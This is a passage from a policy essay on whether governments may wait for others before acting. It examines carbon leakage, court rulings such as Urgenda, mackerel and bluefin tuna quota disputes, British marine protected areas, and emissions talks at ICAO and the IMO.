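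In Branger and Quirion's pooled models, border charges lowered mean leakage from 14 to 6 per cent. When they compared otherwise similar cases, the reduction was about 6 percentage points. Some leakage remains because a charge on imported steel does not reverse the fall in world coal and oil prices. The EU's charge also gives no refund to European exporters, who still pay the carbon price when they compete abroad. In July 2025 the European Commission announced plans to address this problem for exporters.

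Border charges shift part of the burden to countries outside the scheme, and total world welfare fell in the few models for which it was reported. Trading partners may also see the charges as protectionism and retaliate. Still, a government that cites leakage in heavy industry should explain why a border charge or free permits would not deal with it.

### Whether free riding explains the delay

If leakage is often modest, something else may explain why governments delay. Aklin and Mildenberger see domestic conflict as the main cause, and they argue that the facts people cite as evidence of free riding usually fit that explanation just as well. A government that refuses to act while others do nothing may be worried about free riders, or it may be protecting its coal industry.

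Kennard and Schnakenberg dispute that free-rider theory predicts inaction without a treaty, and a simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide and that 2 per cent of the damage falls on one country. A government that cares only about its own citizens will make every cut that costs less than $2 a tonne, with or without a treaty. It will refuse a cut that costs $30 a tonne, although the world would gain a net $70, so it acts and free rides at the same time. Evidence that countries pass climate laws without a treaty therefore does not refute the theory. The test is whether they do much less than they would if they counted everyone's benefit.

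Domestic conflict fits the Australian and American records better than free riding alone does. Minchin's proposal in 2000 came from concern for one industry, and Bush cited coal and electricity prices as his reasons for sparing power plants. But the two explanations also work together, because an industry that dislikes a carbon price can argue against it more persuasively by pointing to foreign competitors who pay none.

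The Senate's condition also applied to agreements after Kyoto, and the Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* invoked it before the Copenhagen talks of 2009. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, developing countries, including China, submitted climate targets alongside industrialised ones. This partly met the condition, although countries chose their own targets and the agreement did not oblige them to achieve them. Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, remarks on the "curious absence" of the resolution from evaluations of Paris. In 2017 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave, complaining that the agreement let China increase its emissions for years. A critic could say that the condition changed as other countries came closer to meeting it, while a defender could say that China had met it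 only on paper.

The right remedy depends on why a government is waiting. If it fears free riders, a treaty with penalties should change its behaviour. If it is protecting an industry, it will probably find another reason to wait once the treaty exists, and helping the workers and regions that stand to lose may do more than the treaty.

### Whether others' inaction removes a duty

A government may accept that cutting its own emissions would do some good but deny that it must do so while others do nothing. Several courts have rejected that defence.

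In December 2019, in *Urgenda*, a case brought by a Dutch environmental foundation, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order that the state cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had argued that Dutch emissions were a very small part of the world total. The court answered that each country is responsible for its own part, and that every reduction leaves more room in the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before it passes a given level of warming. The state had also raised leakage, but the appeal court in The Hague found in 2018 that it had not substantiated the claim, so a government with better evidence could still make that argument.

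In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints by Luisa Neubauer and other young people. The judges accepted that Germany, with about 2 per cent of world emissions, could not stop climate change alone. But they reasoned that Germany must not give other states a reason to hold back, because the problem needs international cooperation. They struck down part of the climate law because it said too little about cuts after 2030 and so risked leaving drastic restrictions to later years. They did not find the 2030 target itself too weak to be lawful. Parliament then raised that target from 55 to 65 per cent below 1990 levels and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

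The US Supreme Court had considered a similar defence in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007. The Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gas emissions from new cars, arguing among other things that growth in China and India would outweigh any reduction and that acting alone might weaken the president's negotiating position with developing countries. By five votes to four, the court held that a small reduction still counts and that these reasons were not valid under the Clean Air Act. It also held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, contrary to what Bush had written in 2001.

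The International Court of Justice gave the broadest answer in July 2025, in an advisory opinion requested by the United Nations General Assembly. The judges concluded that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this duty also binds states outside the climate treaties. A state that suffers harm can invoke the responsibility of one emitting state without pursuing the others. The opinion is not binding, and a claimant would still have to show that a particular state's breach caused its damage.

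Philosophers disagree about how much a country owes when others do not do their part. Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that people have to do only their fair share, meaning what they would have to do if everyone complied. Suppose ten equal countries must together cut 100 million tonnes and five refuse. On Murphy's view, the other five still owe 10 million tonnes each. Philosophers who think those five must take up the slack would ask each of them for up to 20 million.

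The usual example against Murphy involves two bystanders and two drowning children. If one bystander walks away, few people think that the other may rescue one child and leave the second to drown. Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), argues that unfairness among those who owe help is theirs to settle, and that those who need help should not suffer for it. Murphy's supporters can answer that without a limit, the most willing countries would carry an ever larger burden and the unwilling would benefit. But both sides agree that each country owes at least its 10 million tonnes, so the dispute gives a government a reason to refuse extra cuts but not to fall short of its own share.

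### Splitting a package

Climate plans usually contain measures with very different leakage rates. A legislator can therefore ask the question separately for each part. Suppose a government plans to cut 100 million tonnes a year, with these illustrative figures:

| Part | Own cut (million tonnes) | Leakage | Net cut (million tonnes) | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulating homes and cleaner cars | 60 | 5% | 57 | Nobody |
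| Cleaner steel and cement | 30 | 40% | 18 | A few main competitors |
| Closing coal mines that export | 10 | 90% | 1 | Nearly every coal exporter |
| Whole package | 100 | 24% | 76 | |

Total leakage is 24 per cent (last row), but waiting for a global treaty would lose a net cut of 76 million tonnes a year, and the treaty could recover at most the 24 million that leak. The government can adopt the measures for homes and cars at once. For steel and cement, it can name the competitors that matter and use a border charge or free permits until they act. If that lowers leakage to 10 per cent, the net cut from steel and cement rises from 18 to 27 million tonnes. Leakage can fall further when a major competitor acts. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness was 28 per cent when the EU acted alone and 3 per cent when China joined. Only the closure of the mines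 has to wait for a wide agreement, because other exporters would otherwise supply almost all of the missing coal.

For each part that waits, the government should write down who must act and what they must do. The EU did something like this when it offered to raise its 2020 target from 20 to 30 per cent if other countries made comparable efforts.

The method has weaknesses. The parts of a policy interact. For example, a carbon price on power plants also raises the cost of making aluminium, so leakage rates need checking again once the government has chosen which parts to adopt. Splitting a policy can also break a political bargain in which one group accepted a loss in return for another part of the package. And a government that wants to delay will tend to put as much as it can into the part that needs every country to act. It should therefore have to show evidence on leakage for each sector,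 and an independent body should be able to check it.

Australia's cabinet could have split its policy this way in 2002. Its reason for waiting applied to industries that competed with foreign producers, not to homes, cars or land clearing. A trading scheme could have started with electricity and fuel and given exporters free permits until their competitors faced similar costs. That year the Treasury was arguing for broad domestic incentives to adopt cleaner technology, which did not depend on what the United States decided.

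## Counting what the wait costs: mackerel, tuna and protected seas

Some delays do little harm. If countries spend five years agreeing on a standard charging plug, each can adopt it later on much the same terms. Delay does more harm in fishing, because boats keep catching fish during the talks, and those fish would otherwise have bred. A government that waits for others before cutting its catch therefore needs to know how fast the stock is shrinking and how long the talks are likely to last.

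### A stock that shrinks during the talks

Suppose a fish stock of 100 units grows by 20 a year and fleets catch 28 a year. After one year, 92 units remain (100 + 20 − 28). If growth stays at 20, the stock loses 8 units every year. But fewer fish usually produce fewer young. If the stock instead grows by 20 per cent of its size, it adds only 18.4 units in the second year, and the catch of 28 leaves it 9.6 units smaller.

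| After year | Stock with constant growth | Stock with growth of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 92 | 92 |
| 2 | 84 | 82.4 |
| 3 | 76 | 70.9 |
| 4 | 68 | 57.1 |
| 5 | 60 | 40.5 |

The fish would last more than 12 years with constant growth, but with falling growth fewer than 28 units are left in the seventh year, too few for the fleets to take their usual catch.

Suppose the countries agree at the end of year five and stop fishing until the stock is back at 100, which takes another five years. Over the ten years they catch 140 units, whereas a steady catch of 20 a year would have given them 200 and left the same stock. By waiting, they lose 60 units, or three years of sustainable catch. In real stocks, survivors often grow faster when they have less competition for food, which slows the decline, but a stock below a certain size may produce too few young to recover quickly.

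If talks have the same chance p of succeeding each year, they take 1/p years on average, which is five years at 20 per cent and twenty years at 5 per cent. Planning for the average is risky, because talks with a 20 per cent chance fail six years in a row about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶). After six years, the stock in the right-hand column is down to about 21.

The same formula helps assess the worry that acting alone makes agreement less likely. Suppose harm continues at a steady rate until there is an agreement, and a unilateral measure removes 30 per cent of it. Acting alone then reduces the total expected harm unless it cuts the yearly chance of agreement by at least 30 per cent, for example from 20 per cent to 14 per cent. A minister who says early action would spoil the talks should be able to estimate roughly how much it would lower that chance.

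### Mackerel: agreement on the total but not on the shares

North-east Atlantic mackerel swim through the waters of six coastal parties: the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia also fishes the stock, mostly in international waters. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that advises governments, recommends a maximum catch each year. In several recent years the coastal parties accepted that figure as the total but could not agree how to divide it, so each set its own quota in the meantime.

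The dispute grew when mackerel began feeding farther north and west. Icelandic landings rose from 4,000 tonnes in 2006 to 112,000 in 2008, and Faroese landings from 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). The countries that already fished the stock did not reduce their own catches to compensate. Norway, the EU and the Faroe Islands had a three-party agreement from 2014 to 2020, but since then the coastal states have largely set their own quotas, according to the Norwegian fisheries directorate's *Regulering av fisket etter makrell i 2026* (2025).

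The table below uses ICES's figures up to 2025, taking the upper end where ICES advised a range. "Stock" means the spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed. The 2026 quota total combines the coastal states' quotas with Russia's. The coastal states' quotas came to about 108 per cent of a limit of 299,010 tonnes, according to a letter from the European Commission (2026), and Russia's was 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The 2026 catch and stock are estimates from *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), by Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet.

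| Year | Advised catch (thousand tonnes) | Sum of quotas (thousand tonnes) | Quotas above advice | Catch (thousand tonnes) | Spawning stock (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572 | 885 | 55% | 877 | 8.9 |
| 2011 | 672 | 959 | 43% | 950 | 10.5 |
| 2012 | 639 | 927 | 45% | 900 | 11.2 |
| 2013 | 542 | 906 | 67% | 937 | 12.3 |
| 2014 | 1,011 | 1,392 | 38% | 1,402 | 12.9 |
| 2015 | 906 | 1,229 | 36% | 1,216 | 12.0 |
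| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 37% | 1,100 | 11.3 |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 37% | 1,161 | 9.6 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 81% | 1,024 | 8.7 |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 12% | 838 | 7.6 |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 18% | 1,032 | 6.4 |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 41% | 1,083 | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 49% | 1,047 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 52% | 1,057 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 34% | 898 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 32% | 755 (estimate) | 2.7 |
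| 2026 | 174 | about 390 | about 124% | about 400 | 3.2 |

From 2010 to 2024 the fleets caught about 4.1 million tonnes more than the upper end of the advice. That excess is larger than the 2025 spawning stock, although many of those fish would have died of other causes by then.

Overfishing was only part of the reason for the decline. ICES currently estimates that the rate of fishing stayed below the level that gives the largest long-term catch in every year from 2009 to 2021. But the number of two-year-old fish joining the stock fell from about 27 billion in 2012 to under 3 billion in 2023. The stock's growth, which the small example above illustrates, had dropped for reasons that quotas alone do not explain. The countries then failed to adjust their quotas, which totalled about 1.19 million tonnes every year from 2021 to 2023 while the spawning stock shrank by almost a third.

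The advice was also sometimes wrong. For 2019, ICES first recommended a catch of about 318,000 tonnes, then raised the figure to 770,000 after reworking its assessment. A country that doubted the first figure would have been right. But scientific error can't explain why quotas exceeded the advice in all 17 years. Such error is a reason to review catch limits each year, not to wait for an agreement on shares.

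Waiting also gave each country a reason to fish more. Countries point to past catches when they claim a share, so a country that holds back may weaken its own case. Norway's landings rose from 212,000 tonnes in 2020 to 294,000 in 2022, and Faroese landings from 69,000 tonnes in 2020 to 176,000 in 2023. Governments found it easier to close the central Arctic Ocean to commercial fishing, where no fleet yet had a catch to defend.

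In March 2019 the mackerel fisheries lost the Marine Stewardship Council's blue label for sustainable fisheries. World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting* attributes the loss to continued overfishing and the poor state of the stock. Quotas were closest to the advice in 2019 and 2020, but by 2021 they were again 41 per cent above it.

### The cut for 2026 and the partial deal

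In September 2025 ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70 per cent below its previous advice and 77 per cent below the expected 2025 catch. The spawning stock had fallen below the critical limit of about 3.07 million tonnes, the lowest level that had produced good numbers of young fish in the past. ICES estimated a 50 per cent chance that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027 at the advised catch, and a 39 per cent chance with no fishing at all.

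On 15 December 2025 four of the six coastal parties, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom, reached a deal. Their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) set the 2026 limit at 299,010 tonnes and gave them 79.45 per cent of the total between them. The deal is an interim measure that applies while the talks continue. It runs through 2028 and then carries on unless a party gives 12 months' notice or the parties agree on something else. Britain also recorded that accepting a smaller share for now would not affect the larger one it has under its trade agreement with the EU.

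The catch limit was 71 per cent above the advice. The four parties took the figure from another ICES scenario, which reduced fishing in proportion to the stock but left out the further cut ICES makes when a stock is below its critical limit. ICES estimated that this would raise the chance of the stock being below its critical limit in 2027 from 50 to 57 per cent.

The EU had proposed its own 2026 limit, which other members of the regional fisheries commission opposed. The EU accused them of being reluctant to accept the science, according to FiskerForum's *Coastal States kick back on mackerel advice* (2025). It then adopted the four parties' higher limit for its own fleet, which the European Commission said kept a "level playing field". The EU faced a prisoner's dilemma, because if it had held back alone, its boats would have lost income and others would have caught much of the fish it left.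 It could still fairly say that it had tried to lower the total, although it also refused to accept a smaller share. The European Commission complained that Norway and Britain had taken much larger shares than in 2020.

Quotas in 2026, including Russia's, added up to about 130 per cent of the limit. In August 2026 the regional commission capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members from refuelling boats or transferring fish at sea to support catches above the cap. ICES reports that about 90 per cent of Russia's catch used to come from those waters, so the cap could have a large effect if members can enforce it.

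The four-party deal did not bring fishing down to the advised level, but the total catch fell by nearly half, from about 755,000 tonnes to about 400,000. The Norwegian scientist responsible for mackerel, Are Salthaug, called it a sharp cut. The estimated stock rose to 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical limit, helped by a fair number of two-year-old fish. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the improvement vindicated the 2026 catch limit. The outcome was better than the odds suggested, but the young fish were partly luck, and a catch limit can carry a high risk even when the bad outcome doesn't happen.

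ICES advised a mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. This was 102 per cent more than its previous advice and 18 per cent more than the limit the coastal states had set, but about 11 per cent less than the expected catch. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) therefore reported a cut, while the Scottish industry welcomed an increase. Anyone judging a promise to cut catches should ask what baseline it uses, and the actual catch matters most to the stock. Salthaug put the risk of the stock falling below the critical limit in 2028 at 33 per cent, even if the fleets follow the advice.

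On 23 October 2026 the coastal states agreed on a total quota for 2027, according to Kringvarp Føroya's *Semja um makrelin* (2026), but they still had no full agreement on shares. The European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026) reports that a round of talks in March had ended without progress. In November the head of Russia's delegation said that quota shares for mackerel and similar stocks remained unsettled, according to Sedova's *Российская делегация участвует в сессии международной комиссии по рыболовству в Северо-восточной Атлантике* (2026).

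In every year from 2010 to 2026, the coastal states failed to agree on quotas that covered everyone. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to turn such a record into a probability, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This puts the chance of agreement next year at 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent, and the average wait at 19 years. That is probably too pessimistic, because partial deals have grown from two parties in 2023 to three in 2024 and four in 2025. But even a 20 per cent chance would mean waiting five more years on average, and the stock is only just above its critical limit.

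The parties do not have to settle their shares before cutting the catch. If every country had cut its 2026 quota by about 23 per cent, the total would have matched the limit and the relative shares would have stayed the same. Each could have declared that the cut did not affect its claim. The countries that had recently raised their quotas most would gain most from such a formula, so the others might refuse it. A refusal would at least make clear that the dispute is about money rather than how many fish can safely be caught.

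### Bluefin tuna: deferring to a body that then acted

Governments sometimes wait for another body and turn out to be right. Atlantic bluefin tuna are managed by the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), whose member governments set catch limits. For the larger, eastern stock, which breeds in the Mediterranean, scientists had advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes. ICCAT allowed 29,500 tonnes for 2007, and its scientists later estimated that boats caught about 61,000. Independent reviewers wrote in 2008 that ICCAT's management of the fishery was widely regarded as "an international disgrace".

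In October 2009 Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in Atlantic bluefin tuna under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). Japan, which bought most of the catch, led the opposition and argued that the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) was the right body to deal with the problem. At the CITES conference in Doha in March 2010, governments rejected the ban by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions. They also rejected, by 72 votes to 43, an EU version that would have delayed the ban until May 2011 to give ICCAT one more chance to act.

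ICCAT cut the eastern quota from 22,000 tonnes for 2009 to 13,500 for 2010 and 12,900 for 2011, shortened fishing seasons, and tightened inspection and catch records. The stock recovered faster than most scientists had expected, and ICCAT raised the quota to 36,000 tonnes by 2020 and 40,570 by 2023. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern", although the smaller western stock remained depleted.

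Opponents of the ban can argue that the wait was justified. ICCAT had the legal power to set quotas, it met every year, and its members had already divided the catch. It also kept the quota close to the scientific advice for several years after the proposed ban failed, when it could have relaxed. A ban might have worked less well, since Japan had said it would opt out, and illegal trade could have continued.

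Supporters of the ban can answer that the threat of it led ICCAT to cut its quota. ICCAT made its biggest cut, from a planned 2010 quota of 19,950 tonnes, in November 2009, while governments were deciding how to vote on Monaco's proposal. At its first meeting after the ban failed, it cut the quota by only another 600 tonnes. Some threat remained even then, because CITES would meet again in 2013 and the US government was considering whether to list the tuna as endangered under American law, which it declined to do in May 2011.

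The timing suggests that the threat caused the sudden cut, and the later years suggest that ICCAT could keep to a sensible limit once it had one. Several good years for young tuna also helped, and we cannot know what would have happened without Monaco's proposal. A government can learn from this case to ask, when someone proposes leaving a problem to another body, what will happen if that body does nothing. The mackerel states have never faced anything as costly as a trade ban. They lost a sustainability label, and European supermarkets have pressed them for a long-term solution, as reported in *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026).

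### British protected areas: waiting because the law required it

Britain had a stronger excuse for not stopping trawlers in its offshore protected areas. Trawlers drag heavy nets across the seabed, and the damage can last longer than any negotiation. Sand may recover within a few years, but reefs take much longer, as do slow-growing animals such as the ocean quahog, a clam found in the North Sea that can live for centuries.

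Under the EU's fisheries rules, Britain could restrict its own boats anywhere in its waters, but it could not by itself restrict other member states' boats more than 12 nautical miles from shore. To do that, it had to agree a joint recommendation with the states that fished there, and the European Commission then decided whether to make it law. British ministers who said that they could not simply ban foreign trawlers were right, and they could cite article 11 of the EU's 2013 fisheries regulation.

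The Dogger Bank is a large, shallow sandbank in the North Sea. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands each have part of it, and Britain has made its part a protected area. The three countries spent years drafting joint restrictions that would have closed only some of the British site to trawling. The restrictions had not become law when Britain left the EU's fisheries rules at the end of 2020.

The Fisheries Act 2020 gave the Marine Management Organisation, the regulator for English waters, the power to restrict all boats in offshore sites. In June 2022 it banned trawling and other towed bottom gear across the whole British part of the Dogger Bank, about 12,000 square kilometres, and introduced restrictions in three other areas. The regulator achieved more in 18 months than the joint talks had in years, which shows that the legal obstacle had been real.

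But the law explains only part of the delay. Britain could have banned its own trawlers from these sites before 2021, though this would have done little where most of the boats were foreign and could have taken their place. It could also have asked the European Commission for urgent help, as it did for the Darwin Mounds, cold-water coral mounds off Scotland. The Commission closed that area to bottom trawling in August 2003, and EU ministers made the closure permanent the following year.

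Britain also did not act everywhere once it was free to. Ministers had aimed to put restrictions in place in about 40 English offshore sites by the end of 2024. The regulator added 13 sites in March that year, and in June 2025 the government was still consulting on 41 more. Surveys, consultation and objections from fishing companies took time and would have slowed any government. A critic who accepted the legal excuse in 2019 would have been right to ask ministers then for a list of sites and dates, ready for when the law changed.

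Britain still had duties to its neighbours after it left the EU. In March 2024 it closed its North Sea waters to sandeel fishing to protect seabirds and other animals that eat the fish. The EU, whose Danish fleet caught most of the sandeels, took Britain to arbitration under their trade agreement. In 2025 the tribunal accepted the scientific basis for the closure but found that Britain had not properly weighed the costs to EU boats when it closed English waters. The closure stayed in force.

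## Checking whether the talks can end: emissions from aircraft and ships

ICCAT, the tuna commission, turned out to be worth waiting for. A government considering whether to wait for another body can check five things about that body's talks.

| Check | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Does the body have the power to adopt the measure, and does that power stop others from acting in the meantime? |
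| Decision rule | How many members must agree, and how many can block or postpone a decision? |
| Date | When will the body decide, and has it kept to earlier dates? |
| Who gains from delay | Do the members who can hold up a decision also profit while there is none? |
| Failure | Which rule applies if the talks fail or run late? |

The prospects for ending the long talks on emissions from international flights and shipping changed over time. The Kyoto Protocol left these emissions out of countries' national limits. Article 2.2 instead required industrialised countries to pursue cuts through two United Nations agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

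### Aviation: a one-year exemption that has lasted fifteen

ICAO's council of 36 states can adopt standards by a two-thirds vote, but a country that doesn't want to follow one can notify ICAO that its own rules differ. ICAO can therefore reach a decision over some members' objections, though it has little power to make them comply.

By 2008 ICAO had not agreed on any limit on emissions. The EU then passed a law that brought aviation into its emissions trading scheme from January 2012. Airlines would need permits covering the whole of every flight to or from a European airport, including the parts over oceans or other countries.

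American airlines challenged the law, arguing among other things that Article 2.2 left the matter to ICAO. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against them in December 2011. It held that the airlines could not rely on Article 2.2 because it let the treaty's members decide how and how fast to meet their obligations. It also held that the EU was not regulating foreign airspace, because the law applied only to aircraft that used European airports. The EU therefore had no legal reason to wait for ICAO.

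The political pressure was harder to resist. China forbade its airlines to join the scheme without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary stop American airlines from complying. In November 2012 Connie Hedegaard, the EU's climate commissioner, proposed to "stop the clock" for a year on flights to and from countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. This would give ICAO time to agree on a global measure at its 2013 assembly. Hedegaard said the law would automatically apply in full again if ICAO failed. Flights within the EEA still needed permits.

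| Exemption became law | Years exempted | What the EU was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 2012 | ICAO's 2013 assembly |
| April 2014 | 2013–2016 | ICAO's 2016 assembly |
| December 2017 | 2017–2023 | Rules for ICAO's scheme and its first years |
| May 2023 | 2024–2026 | An assessment of the scheme by July 2026 |

Each exemption had an end date, after which the original law would have applied again, but EU legislators renewed the exemption three times. They could renew it late because airlines hand in permits the year after they fly. The exemption for 2017 became law only in December of that year. In 2013 the European Commission proposed a middle course, charging only for the part of each flight in European airspace, but legislators kept the full exemption.

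The early part of the wait did produce an agreement. In 2013 ICAO's assembly promised a global scheme by 2016, and in October 2016 it adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). The EU's law probably helped, and *CORSIA at a crossroads* (Barata, Ramirez and Piris-Cabezas, 2026) says the scheme exists partly because of it. Airlines and their governments had a reason to agree because a global scheme could replace a stricter European one.

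CORSIA requires much less of airlines than the EU's scheme does. Under the EU's scheme, an airline that emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on covered flights must hand in 100,000 permits. CORSIA requires offsets only for emissions above a baseline, and only on routes between participating countries. If 15 per cent of emissions on covered routes are above the baseline, the same airline must offset 15,000 tonnes, usually by paying for cuts outside aviation. The climate benefits only if those cuts would not have happened anyway.

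Airlines had to offset nothing for 2021 to 2023. The original baseline was the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions, but after the pandemic cut air traffic, ICAO's council changed it to 2019 alone, and emissions stayed below that level. ICAO has since lowered the baseline to 85 per cent of 2019 emissions. It expects airlines to owe 100 to 150 million tonnes of offsets for 2024 to 2026, due by 31 January 2028. Barata and colleagues report that only about 41 million eligible credits were available by July 2026.

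Even if airlines meet that duty in full, the offsets would cover only roughly 6 to 8 per cent of three years' emissions at the 2019 level. The baseline of about 500 million tonnes a year implies that international aviation emitted about 590 million tonnes in 2019, which would come to about 1,770 million over three years. Ten years after ICAO adopted the scheme, airlines' first deadline for offsetting emissions has still not arrived.

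### The 2026 review and its next deadline

When EU legislators renewed the exemption in 2023, they set two conditions for judging CORSIA. ICAO had to strengthen the scheme, and the participating countries had to account for at least 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. Both are much easier to check than a condition such as "when the talks conclude". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) found that neither had been met. Euronews (2026) cites an industry-backed estimate that CORSIA covers about 60 per cent of emissions.

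CORSIA's defenders can object to the timing, because the share could soon pass 70 per cent. The number of volunteer countries rose from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter June 2026* (2026), and participation becomes mandatory in 2027 for countries with large aviation sectors. Passing 70 per cent would not meet the other condition, because adding countries does not make the baseline stricter.

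The Commission proposed to require permits from 2029 for flights from the EEA to airports within 5,000 kilometres of the largest airport in the centre of the EU, presumably Frankfurt. The rule would cover a flight from Paris to Dubai but not one from Paris to New York. *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, estimates that the proposal would cover about 59 per cent of emissions from departing flights. The group says that leaving out American and Chinese airports lowers the risk of retaliation. The Commission's stated reason for the distance limit was that passengers on the shorter routes can most easily switch to connecting flights through hubs outside Europe. Airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA.

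The same day, ICAO (2026) objected that the proposal would undermine the only global measure and could charge airlines twice. The deduction largely answers the complaint about double charging. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, adds that the EU helped create CORSIA and has a responsibility to implement it in full. That is a fair argument against dropping CORSIA, but the Commission proposes to keep it and add further charges.

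The Commission would assess CORSIA again in 2032. If the scheme is working well, the EU would return to charging mainly for flights within Europe. If it is not, the Commission "may consider" charging for all departing flights, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). SASHA Coalition's *EU ETS proposal* criticises this plan because only success would have a definite consequence. Governments that want to avoid a European charge would have more reason to strengthen CORSIA if failure automatically led to a wider charge.

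The current exemption ends on 31 December 2026, and Barata and colleagues expect negotiations on the replacement to run into 2027. Destination 2050, an industry alliance, acknowledged in a letter that the wider scope would return automatically and asked the Commission not to let the exemption lapse during the negotiations. Airlines do not have to hand in permits for 2027 until September 2028, so legislators could again renew the exemption after it expires.

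### Shipping: acting during the talks

The IMO has a stronger decision rule than ICAO. Countries in its treaty on air pollution from ships can amend the rules by a two-thirds majority of those voting. An amendment then takes effect unless objections come from a third of the members or from members with at least half of the world's merchant shipping. In 2011 members used this procedure to adopt efficiency standards for new ships, but they did not agree on a price for emissions.

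EU legislators warned in a 2018 law that either the IMO or the EU should start acting on shipping emissions from 2023. In May 2023 they extended the EU's emissions trading scheme to large ships from January 2024. The scheme covers all emissions on voyages between EU ports and half of those on voyages between an EU port and one elsewhere. If a voyage from Singapore to Rotterdam emits 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the shipping company must count 1,000 tonnes. Because the EU phased in the charge, the company needs permits for only 400 of those tonnes for a 2024 voyage, but for all 1,000 for a 2026 voyage.

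The IMO talks continued after the EU acted. In July 2023 member states set a target of net-zero emissions by or around 2050, and in April 2025 they approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The framework set two limits on greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy, which would have tightened every year. In 2028 a ship whose fuel matched the 2008 average would have exceeded the looser limit by 4 per cent of its emissions and the stricter one by 17 per cent. Its owner would have paid $380 a tonne on that 4 per cent and $100 a tonne on the other 13, or about $28 per tonne the ship emitted. The money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries and reward cleaner fuels.

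The framework still needed formal adoption, so the IMO called a special session in October 2025. The United States opposed it and threatened supporters with visa restrictions and port fees. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Adoption needed two-thirds of the votes, but an adjournment needed only a simple majority. Someone who checks only the vote needed to adopt a rule will therefore underestimate how easily members can delay it.

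The adjournment set a date for resuming but no rule for what would happen if members were still divided. The framework came through another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). But when the IMO's environment committee met in London that December, the special session did not resume, and member states agreed on an outline for a new text instead of voting on the framework. The rules would now take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). Talks will resume in April 2027, with another key meeting that October.

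The outline is weaker than the framework. It starts with one limit that would later split into two, but does not specify when or how strict the limits would be. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline would also let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund, and possibly earn a return. Tonga's delegation feared that members would have the same fights at the next session.

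The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Ships sail under many flags, so a rule does need broad cooperation. But seeking unity gives a minority more power to block a rule than the treaty does. The World Resources Institute (2026), in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, reports that most countries still backed the framework's core design.

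Oil producers gain from the delay because ships keep burning oil. Shipowners' interests are mixed. They avoid a new charge, but their main trade body, the International Chamber of Shipping, says they need certainty before spending billions on ships that use cleaner fuels.

The EU charge continues whatever the IMO does, so a failure of the IMO talks would do less harm to the climate than if the EU had waited. In July 2026 the Commission proposed extending the charge to smaller ships. It also proposed reviewing the charge if the IMO adopts a measure, so that companies do not pay twice. This commitment is looser than an equivalence clause, because the EU would have to review its charge but not necessarily give it up.

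### Whether acting first weakens a country's hand

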